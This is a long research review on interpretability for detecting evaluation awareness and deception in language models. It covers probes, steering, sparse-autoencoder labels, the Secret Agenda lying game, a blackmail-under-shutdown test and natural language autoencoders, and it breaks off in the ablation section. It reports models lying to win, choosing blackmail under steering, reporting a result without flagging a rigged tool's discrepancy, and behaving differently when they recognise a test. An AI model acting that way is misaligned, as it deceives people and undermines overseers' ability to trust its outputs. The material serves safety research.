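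Models make a similar mistake when asked directly whether a prompt is an evaluation. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested a range of open models on Devbunova's crossed prompts. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's AUROC fell from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.508 on the crossed prompts (guessing gives 0.5), and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. The best of 32 runs reached only 0.622.

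### The wording of the contrast

A researcher can remove differences in format and topic by using the same task text on both sides of the comparison and changing only an announcement placed around it. One announcement might describe a supervised trial, and the other a live chat. The researcher must still choose the announcements' wording, and Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much that choice matters.

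Noël wrote six announcements of evaluation and six of ordinary use, and paired each evaluation announcement with each ordinary-use one. The task text was identical within each of the 36 pairs, and each pair gave one direction per model. A direction's score was the distance of its AUROC from 0.5, at its best layer, on 400 other prompts. Earlier studies had compared such scores across models to find out whether larger models are more aware of tests.

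In four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. It was positive for 21 contrasts and negative for 15. When an announcement of a trial monitored by human supervisors was contrasted with an agent halfway through a job, the correlation was +0.94. It was −0.02 when the same announcement was contrasted with a model serving an app, and −0.82 when it was contrasted with a private chat. Two published studies had disagreed about the sign of this relationship, and both results fall within the range.

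A correlation across four models can easily be extreme by chance. To check for this, Noël split the test prompts in half and computed the 36 slopes on each half. The two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the shorter test, so a wording's slope is largely reproducible on new prompts. Correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2.

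The directions themselves differed too. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two directions built from the same wording but different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions built from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A component common to all 36 wordings accounted for 27 per cent of the variance in the directions. Averaging directions over many wordings would preserve this component and shrink the rest.

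Even a careful contrast can combine two ideas. The LessWrong post *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment* describes a direction built by telling a model either that a program would grade its answers or that a human would evaluate them. People associate automatic grading with checking correctness, and human evaluation with judging quality. The post separates the two ideas and reports that the original direction has a cosine of 0.45 with the part about who grades and 0.46 with the part about what is graded, so the label "automated grading" fits both parts about equally well.

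### Why more wordings help and more test prompts don't

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in 1972 for measurements that depend on the measurer's choices. For example, a pupil's mark on a school essay depends on the pupil, the examiner and the question, and also on how the examiner responds to that pupil's style. If one examiner likes long sentences, having them mark twenty more essays gives a more precise estimate of the same biased opinion. Adding examiners with different tastes makes the biases average out.

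In Noël's study the models take the place of pupils, the wordings of examiners and the test prompts of questions. The theory divides the variance in the scores among these sources and their combinations. On the Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8 per cent of it. The reliability of a ranking of models is then

G = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw/k + σ²ₘᵢ/n + σ²ᵣ/(kn)),

where k is the number of wordings and n the number of blocks of test prompts. The term σ²ₘ is the variance between models. The next two terms describe how far the ranking changes with the wording (σ²ₘw) and with the prompts (σ²ₘᵢ), and σ²ᵣ is what remains. A wording that raises every model's score equally doesn't appear in the formula, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

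With one wording, G was 0.018. As n grows, the last two terms disappear but σ²ₘw stays, so G cannot exceed σ²ₘ/(σ²ₘ + σ²ₘw). This limit was 0.021, so σ²ₘw was about 47 times σ²ₘ. Using k wordings divides σ²ₘw by k, so G could approach 0.541 as k grows with the number of test prompts held fixed.

Noël estimates that it would take about nine wordings to reach a reliability of 0.80, a common standard, if the models really differed as much as the published scores suggest. For the much smaller differences measured across the Qwen2.5 models, no number of wordings would be enough without more test prompts. For OLMo-2, the estimate from that family's own data was ten wordings.

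These figures come from only four to six models per family, and the share of variance due to the model was higher for Qwen3 (3.2 per cent) and OLMo-2 (13.1 per cent). A low share doesn't mean that the models lack evaluation awareness. If all four Qwen2.5 models recognised tests equally well, differences between them would contribute almost nothing to the variance. The analysis undermines comparisons between models that use a single wording, and Noël draws a conclusion only about the method of measurement.

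Like the wording, the implementation involves hidden choices. Noël wrote twelve versions of a published procedure, all consistent with its description but different in details such as which layers to include and how to encode line breaks. The choice of version accounted for 27.5 per cent of the variance, more than any other single source.

### Whether a real signal survives

Nayan and colleagues argue that a real signal remains beyond the format effects. They trained a probe on prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about their own circumstances, and then rewrote the prompts. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's accuracy at identifying evaluations fell from 57.5 to as low as 33.8 per cent, but the probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above. They conclude that rewriting changes the model's answer but leaves the representation intact.

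These rewrites left the confound in place, however, because they added an instruction before or after each prompt and kept the original text. In this dataset the evaluation prompts are multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests. Noël showed that a classifier using only word counts separates them with an AUROC of 0.993, with words such as "choice" marking the evaluation prompts and "write" marking the user requests. A probe for format would therefore also have worked on the rewritten prompts.

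Nayan and colleagues also applied probes built from contrasting announcements to Devbunova's crossed prompts, using ten Gemma models. AUROCs at the best layer were between 0.63 and 0.75, which suggests some signal beyond format. But the averages across layers were close to chance (0.5), and picking the best of 25 to 47 layers raises the score even when there is no signal.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, give similar evidence from six models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built directions from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they referred to evaluation or ordinary use. At the best layer, every model's direction separated an honesty benchmark from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. The benchmark and the conversations also differ in topic, style and length, but Heidari and colleagues argue that a direction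 built from matched pairs is unlikely to track those differences. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at each layer, though the comparison did not select the best layer for them.

Noël took the contrast pairs released with a published study, randomly swapped which member of each pair counted as "evaluation", then built and scored a direction in the same way as the study. Such a direction carries no information about evaluation, yet across four models and two prompt formats its score was 70 to 116 per cent of the published one. The two classes of test prompts are so different that many arbitrary directions partly separate them, and choosing the best layer raises the score further.

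One published result held up, but only under the weaker of the two checks. An earlier study of 15 models had reported a correlation of 0.600 between model size and this kind of score. After Noël subtracted the gain expected from choosing the best layer, the correlation was still 0.561. Noël could not run the stronger check, the content-free control, on those models.

### A model with a known answer

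None of these tests records whether the model recognised each prompt as a test. Researchers can get such a record by training a model to signal when it recognises one. Donnelly and colleagues describe work in which Hua and others trained a model to add type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluation but not in ordinary use. The model also learned to treat any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a test. Steering the model towards ordinary use made it write fewer type hints. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) note in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* that this worked even with an evaluation cue still in the prompt.

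Hua and others built the link between evaluation and type hints themselves, so they knew which behaviour an evaluation-awareness direction should change. But their cue was artificial, and Donnelly and colleagues wanted a model that inferred evaluation from ordinary prompts. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that write the symbol § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training suppressed any mention of tests in the model's reasoning, leaving the symbol as the main sign that the model had recognised an evaluation.

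The symbol appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to MMLU questions but in only 5.0 per cent of answers to HarmBench's harmful requests. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3 per cent, and telling it that it was not in an evaluation lowered the MMLU figure to 0.1 per cent. The symbol therefore depends on more than format. But when the model was told neither, it responded mainly to exam-like cues and little to cues about the purpose of a request, so even this label is only partly accurate.

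Directions built from contrasting announcements barely predicted the symbol, with median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56 across four datasets. The best probe, trained on reasoning that mentioned tests, reached 0.66. One direction from Hua et al. scored 0.93 on a single dataset, but a confound explains much of that score. Every prompt in that dataset began with "Answer" or "Make", and the opening word alone predicted the symbol with an AUROC of 0.97.

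The same direction did change the model's behaviour. Steering towards evaluation raised the symbol's frequency on HarmBench from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent, and steering away lowered it to 0.2 per cent. On WildChat, a set of real user conversations, steering towards evaluation raised the frequency from 14.8 to 37.5 per cent, and steering away lowered it to 0.9 per cent. A direction can therefore be useful for controlling behaviour even if it is a poor measure of the model's state on individual prompts. These figures compare steered runs with unsteered ones, so they don't show how much a random direction of the same size would have changed the frequency.

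### Effects on behaviour, with and without random controls

Heidari and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the probe's readings and the effects of steering. A language model scored the outputs for signs of evaluation awareness on a scale from 0 to 3. The scores were only weakly related to the readings, and for four of the six models the strongest rank correlation was lower than one obtained with random directions. At least 93.9 per cent of outputs scored 0, which left little variation to predict. Steering towards evaluation nevertheless raised the average score, again compared with unsteered outputs, by about 0.2 in one model and 1.5 in another.

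Nayan and colleagues compared steering towards evaluation with steering along random directions. Steering at a single layer changed AUROCs by no more than 0.017 in three models. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards evaluation at three layers together, its AUROC for distinguishing evaluation transcripts from real ones fell from 0.676 to 0.552. Steering along a random direction changed it by only 0.009.

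They report that random controls reproduced none of their effects, but their results for steering towards ordinary use contradict this. Without steering, the model answered "evaluation" 11.5 percentage points more often for evaluation transcripts than for real ones. Steering towards ordinary use cut that gap by 6.0 points, and steering in a random direction cut it by 5.3, so most of the effect could have come from disturbing the network in any direction. According to a second-hand summary by the outlet gentic.news, control vectors also changed behaviour as much as the evaluation-awareness vectors in a replication of Anthropic's steering method.

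Even if a labelled direction has a larger effect than a random one, its label may be wrong. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with SAE features. Features related to sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, raised evaluation awareness about as much as features related to scheming. Testing only the scheming features might have suggested a special link between scheming and evaluation awareness.

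The components that researchers change can also contain a confound. Feng and colleagues looked for neurons in the reasoning model QwQ-32B whose activity differed between sentences mentioning a test and the rest of the same reasoning. They fixed the strongest 5,000 at their average value outside such sentences. Before the change, QwQ-32B and three versions of another model, OLMo 3, mentioned a test in 12.6 to 51.8 per cent of outputs. Afterwards, they did so in at most 1.4 per cent. Fixing random neurons from the same layers had little effect.

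In QwQ-32B the intervention also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. This drop cannot be explained entirely by the model no longer mentioning tests, even if it refuses more when it recognises one. Feng and colleagues measured refusals on questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 neurons still lowered the refusal rate on these questions from 56.5 to 46.4 per cent, compared with 54.5 per cent when they used random neurons.

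The selected neurons also contributed directly to refusal. Let Δ be the change that the intervention makes to a layer's output, and r̂ a refusal direction of length 1. Feng and colleagues repeated the intervention with Δ − (r̂·Δ)r̂ in place of Δ, which removes the part of the change along r̂ and keeps the rest. Mentions of tests stayed rare, but about half of the lost refusals returned. They estimated that the missing mentions explained 4 to 10 per cent of the original drop in refusals, and that loss of unspoken awareness explained at most 39 to 47 per cent. A comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, because random neurons match the selected ones in number and layer but not in their connection to refusal. The split between refusal and awareness depends on one estimate of the refusal direction, and any direct effect on refusal outside that direction would be counted as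 loss of awareness.

This result complicates studies that use steering to estimate how a model would behave if it didn't recognise a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, reports that inhibiting evaluation-awareness representations modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour. The model may behave worse when it doesn't recognise a test, or the intervention may have weakened its safe behaviour directly. Nayan and colleagues found the opposite effect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where steering towards evaluation raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points. We therefore can't tell from the label "evaluation awareness" whether steering will make a model more or less safe.

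### Building a crossed design

A crossed design has four steps:

1. *List the confounds.* Write down every way in which the two sets of examples differ apart from the concept, including layout, length, topic, source and tone. A classifier trained on word counts can find differences that the researcher missed, because the words it relies on often name them.

2. *Cross them with the concept.* Collect each combination in equal numbers. Five two-valued confounds and the concept would need 2⁶ = 64 cells, so it is usually more practical to cross the strongest confounds and hold the others constant. When an announcement creates the contrast, vary the wording on both sides. Noël's estimates suggest about ten wordings as a starting point for comparing models.

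3. *Test on the off-diagonal cells.* Report each cell separately, since a high average can hide a cell where the label fails. Keep some sources out of training entirely, so that the probe can't succeed by recognising where a prompt came from.

4. *Score a direction that carries no information about the concept.* Swap the labels within pairs at random, rebuild the direction many times, and give each version the same choice of layers as the real one. The real score should exceed the average of these by a clear margin relative to their spread. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published evaluation-awareness score was 0.190, while content-free directions averaged 0.203 with one prompt layout and 0.220 with the other.

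## Checking labels that were written automatically

In the evaluation-awareness studies, researchers began with a concept and looked for a direction that matched it. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the features are found first and named afterwards. Training produces tens of thousands of them, far more than people can read through, so a language model names them. A researcher interested in deception can then search the names.

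### How a language model writes and scores a label

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe the usual procedure, which has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text and record the feature's activation at every token (a word or part of a word).
2. Collect the passages where the feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. Its answer becomes the label.
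3. Give the label to a language model with further passages, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations. The agreement between them is the label's score.

The third step has several versions. In simulation, the language model predicts the feature's activation on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. This takes a lot of compute, so many studies use yes-or-no questions instead. In detection, the language model picks out the passages that contain an activating token. In fuzzing, it judges whether the feature is active on the marked tokens in a passage.

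Suppose the passages that activate a feature most strongly all report untrue claims by politicians, and the language model labels the feature "falsehoods in political speech". In a detection test, the model then uses this label to predict which of 20 new passages activate the feature. Ten of them do. If the model picks nine of those ten and one of the others, it classifies 18 passages correctly and the label scores 90 per cent.

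### Why the score ignores the feature's effect

The procedure above uses a feature's coefficient fᵢ and ignores its decoder direction dᵢ. If someone swapped the decoder directions of a "bananas" feature and a "deception" feature, turning up "deception" would push the model towards writing about bananas. The SAE's reconstructions would get worse, but both labels would keep the same scores because each feature would still be active on the same texts.

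Real features can differ in this way too. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, describes two features that were active when a model answered the question "What is the color of grass?" They came from a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but has features that write to later layers. Both features responded to the word "green" in similar contexts and directly promoted green-related words. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

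The researchers then checked which later features each of the two was connected to. The one that had seemed inactive fed into features for colour codes in software. When they asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The label "green" fitted both features' activations, but each feature affected only some answers about green.

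To see how common this is, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

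| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than guessing when it had only the activating texts, which most automatic labels are based on. The groups were chosen to be hard, so activating texts may be more informative about a typical feature. Ten groups are also too few for a precise estimate, and the best score is still far from 0.

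### Label scores on networks that have learned nothing

A label score does not necessarily show that a feature reflects something the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotional content, because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. The equivalent test in interpretability is to score labels on a network with random weights, a baseline that researchers also use for probes.

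Heap and colleagues ran this test on Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, keeping each weight matrix's mean and variance. For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, had Llama-3.1-70B label them, and scored the labels by fuzzing. The scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored noticeably lower in the smallest.

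The researchers also ran a control in which every token received a new random vector each time it appeared, so that a word had no consistent form inside the network. Label scores then fell almost to chance. The score therefore measures a consistent relationship between the feature and the text, but a random network preserves many such relationships from its input. For example, a network without any training can produce a feature that responds only to the word "Tuesday", which is easy to label.

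Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. In the random networks, features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens. So trained and random features differed, but the label score did not reflect the difference. The finding may be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others on chess models, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

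### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE to build three baselines. The first had random decoder directions that stayed fixed during training. In the second, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third had a fixed random encoder, so training could adjust only each feature's threshold and decoder direction.

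Korznikov and colleagues compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They measured reconstruction, automatic label scores, and performance on two other common tests, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing measures how well a few features predict a concept such as sentiment. Causal editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without altering other facts about it.

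| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (share of variance explained) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability (automatic label score) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If passing these tests showed that an SAE had found the model's own features, the trained SAEs should have scored clearly higher than the baselines. However, the baselines learned more than the word "random" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target perpendicular to that starting point. In this layer, which has 2,304 dimensions, a uniformly random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given target. The second baseline could therefore learn directions much closer to a target than chance would give. The first baseline could still learn when each feature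 should be active, which is all that a label score measures.

A separate experiment on artificial data avoids this objection because the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical in language models, all four SAEs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent. If SAEs trained on real language models also miss rare directions, a concept that appears rarely in the training text may not get its own feature, and a search for its name will return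 the nearest available label.

### Whether the benchmarks themselves are reliable

The small gaps in the table matter only if they are larger than the noise in the tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection for comparing SAEs. Chanin first scored one SAE, from the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, five times with different random seeds. The automatic label score averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference between two single scores is reliable only if it is at least 0.016. By this standard, the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 is probably more than scoring noise, though Korznikov and colleagues ran that comparison only once, and retraining the SAEs would add more variation.

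Two other tests did badly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the features most associated with one class, such as a profession, and checks whether a probe for that class loses more accuracy than probes for other classes. Spurious correlation removal trains a deliberately biased probe and checks whether removing features reduces the bias. When the tests removed the top 500 features, scores on both fell as SAE training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either test.

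A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations with known features and checked whether the tests tracked the SAEs' true quality. The label score could not be checked this way, because the artificial features have no meaning in natural language for a label to describe. The label score is therefore repeatable, but these experiments don't show how it relates to the true features.

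### Features that stay silent where the label applies

A label can also describe a feature's strongest examples correctly but fail on a whole class of cases. One cause is *feature absorption*, which Korznikov and colleagues list among the known failures of SAEs. It happens because SAE training rewards having few active features.

Suppose the delivery robot's network represents any hazard with a direction u and adds a second, perpendicular direction w when the hazard is a ladder. Both have length 1. An ordinary hazard gives h = u, and a ladder gives h = u + w. An SAE could learn u and w as two features. Representing a ladder would take both features, each with a coefficient of 1, so the coefficients would sum to 2.

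The SAE could instead learn u and (u + w)/√2. The second feature alone then represents a ladder, with a coefficient of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input perfectly, but training favours the second because it represents ladders with fewer active features and a smaller total coefficient. The encoder can keep the first feature off for ladders by computing u·h − w·h, which is 1 for ordinary hazards and 0 for ladders.

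The first feature's strongest examples are all hazards, so a language model labels it "hazard". But the feature is inactive when the hazard is a ladder, because the ladder feature represents that hazard instead. A detection test will rarely reveal this gap. If the test uses 100 moments when the feature is active and 100 when it is inactive, and one of the inactive moments involves a ladder, the label still scores 99.5 per cent. A safety monitor based on the feature would miss every ladder. Removing the feature would also leave the robot's response to ladders unchanged, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't use hazard information when responding to them.

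SAEBench has a separate test for absorption. Chanin left it out of the audit because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than general quality.

### The Secret Agenda

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of automatic labels on an agent's behaviour, studied lying. It adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to two teams and one player secretly leads the minority. Each model received an invented transcript of the first rounds and was told that it was the secret leader. The other players then demanded to know its team. A rule forbade lying but was not enforced, so a model that would probably lose by answering honestly could win by lying.

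The researchers tested 38 models, and all of them lied at least once. To check whether the political theme was responsible, they replaced the teams with Snails and Slugs. All six models tested on that version also lied at least once.

The researchers then looked at SAE features in a Gemma 2 model, using Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs with automatic labels. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

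The researchers next used a Goodfire dashboard that lets users turn labelled features of Llama 3.3 70B up or down. They searched for labels related to deception and tuned more than 100 of the matching features. Even with such features at their minimum, the model still claimed to be a Snail when it was the leader of the Slugs. Turning up the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" didn't stop the lying either. But when they turned down a feature labelled "bananas and banana-related concepts", the model stopped mentioning bananas.

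The bananas result shows that the dashboard had some effect, but stopping a model from mentioning bananas is an easier test than stopping it from lying. A model mentions bananas by producing one of a few words, and a feature that promotes those words can be suppressed directly. The lie "I am a Snail" contains no word connected with deception, and the intervention succeeds only if the model chooses a different claim rather than merely avoiding a topic.

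Several explanations fit the results. The labels may describe texts *about* deception, such as news reports and novels, which need not activate the same features as telling a lie. Absorption could have moved the relevant cases to a feature with another name. The model may have represented the lie as an ordinary move in a bluffing game. Several features may also carry the same information, so the model can still lie when any one of them is suppressed. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that either the labels are inaccurate or the lying depends on computations spread over many features.

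The evidence is also limited. Each model played between 2 and 30 times, too few for meaningful error bars, and the steering tests used only one dashboard and one model. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. The results give good reason not to rely on a feature just because its label mentions deception, but these SAEs may still contain features that matter for lying.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues ignored the labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and compared average feature activations when it traded with those when it refused. The two groups formed visible clusters. Features labelled "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data" were among those that differed most. The researchers take this as evidence that unlabelled activations can help with risk assessment. However, the prompts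 were built from different combinations of phrases, so the clusters may partly reflect wording that made the model more likely to trade. A fair test would hold out some of the phrases and check whether the same features still predicted the model's choice.

### Labels based on what a feature does

The obvious fix is to write the label from a feature's effect on the output, as Gur-Arieh and others proposed in 2025. A feature's connections to later features, as in Anthropic's study, provide related evidence. One case in that study is close to the Secret Agenda. It uses a test in which an AI assistant facing shutdown can blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises this as a test and refuses. Of several features related to desperation, most were connected to later features for discussing desperation, and only one to features for acting on it. Increasing that one made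 the model choose blackmail, while increasing the others did not.

The difference between discussing a state and acting on it would also explain the Secret Agenda results, but nobody has yet applied this method to that paper's deception features. Output-based labels have problems too, because a feature's effect can depend on how strongly it is turned up.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend SAEs against AxBench's conclusion that even simple baselines outperform them on its steering benchmark. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that poor labels were partly to blame, and replaced the labels written by language models with tags that people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

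They treated each SAE feature as a classifier that predicts a tag, such as "baseball", if the feature is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They scored each pairing of feature and tag with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They then discarded features with a low "output score", a measure from Arad and others (2025) that estimates how well a feature will steer, and kept the 50 best pairings.

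To test a pairing, they fixed the feature at a high value while Gemma 2 9B followed ordinary instructions. GPT-4o rated each answer for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The relabelled features scored close to AxBench's reference score for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting still did better.

Bad labels therefore explain some of the SAEs' earlier poor results. But the pipeline keeps only the 50 best matches from a very large dictionary and chooses a separate steering strength for each, so its scores describe the best features rather than typical ones. The concept a user needs may not be among those 50. The tags are also mostly topics, like the bananas in the Secret Agenda, and success with topics is weak evidence of success with a behaviour such as lying.

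### Labels for single neurons

Some researchers have returned to studying the network's own neurons, which avoids the risk that a feature is an artefact of SAE training. A neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of weights and adds the result to the layer's output, so its effect on that output is as easy to look up as its activations. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026).

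Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that a single neuron often seems to respond to many unrelated things only because researchers label neurons by what activates them. This apparent unrelatedness is the traditional objection to interpreting single neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output. An automatic description of its activations doesn't mention that name.

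The John neuron contributes only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its stored weights. A researcher who read those weights without checking the activation's sign would mislabel the neuron.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they chose neurons based on both what activates them and what they add. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

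A clear label for one neuron doesn't explain a whole behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and Arora and colleagues needed about 100 to control one behaviour. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a Goodfire study, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse and can be described concisely. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that the study's sparsity figures come from one model. In a comparison of 23 open models, larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Someone explaining a large model's answer would therefore have more labels to combine, even if every label were accurate.

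### Describing a whole activation in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary of features with written descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one built from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activations h from one layer at one token and writes a short text. The second receives only that text and produces an estimate ĥ of the activations. Training reduces the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has to carry as much information about h as possible. The trained NLAs captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

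This objective doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To start with readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness". Statements about the model's thoughts in an NLA's output may therefore partly reflect the style of those summaries.

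The NLA's descriptions often contain errors. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were correct more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check only claims about the input text against the text itself, so they checked claims about the model's internal state against evidence from other methods.

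Researchers checked some of the NLA's descriptions against training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the model began its Russian reply, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not.

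In another case, Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on it. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, also indicated that the earlier calculation had more influence than the tool's result.

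The researchers also tested some descriptions by intervention. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The NLA described the model as aware of the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the effect can't come from promoting the words in the edited text. The original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the model's public interface.

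They had less success with a rhyme. When the NLA indicated that the model was planning to end a line with "rabbit", they changed the word to "mouse" in the description and steered in the same way, which worked about half the time. Replacing the activations with those rebuilt from the edited text had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it worked in Claude Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. So an accurate description of one layer may describe information that the model mainly uses elsewhere.

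Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no correct answers against which to check the NLA's readings of evaluation awareness, so they tested whether the readings moved in the expected direction. They counted a response as aware if any of the NLA's descriptions at 50 random tokens indicated that the model recognised a test. More than 5 per cent of responses counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned a test. Two of 50 real coding sessions also counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. Steering towards or away from evaluation awareness moved the readings in the expected direction on all six evaluations tested. On 11 evaluations, more realistic versions of the prompts gave equal or lower readings.

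These three checks partly share the confounds of evaluation-awareness probes. The steering vectors came from contrasting a prompt that announced a test with a matched control, and the realistic versions removed benchmark formatting along with other clues. An NLA that only described a prompt's format could have passed that test with the realistic versions without detecting any belief about being evaluated. The researchers tried to prevent this by instructing their grader to ignore descriptions that mentioned only a task's format or subject, and the grader agreed with their judgements on 97 per cent of 186 descriptions. Running the NLA on Devbunova's crossed prompts, especially the ordinary requests rewritten as multiple-choice questions, would test more directly whether it was only describing format.

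## Removing the dimension: how to run and read an ablation

To test whether an agent uses a labelled dimension, a researcher can ablate it while the agent runs and check whether the behaviour changes.

### Choosing a replacement value

The next layer needs a number for every activation, so an ablation has to put something in the dimension's place. Let h be a layer's activations and v a direction of length 1, so that the dimension's value is h·v. The simplest ablations all have the form

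h′ = h − (h·v)v + cv,

where the second term removes the current value and c is its replacement. Suppose h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0). The dimension is then the first activation, with a value of 3. Suppose also that its average over many inputs is 2.

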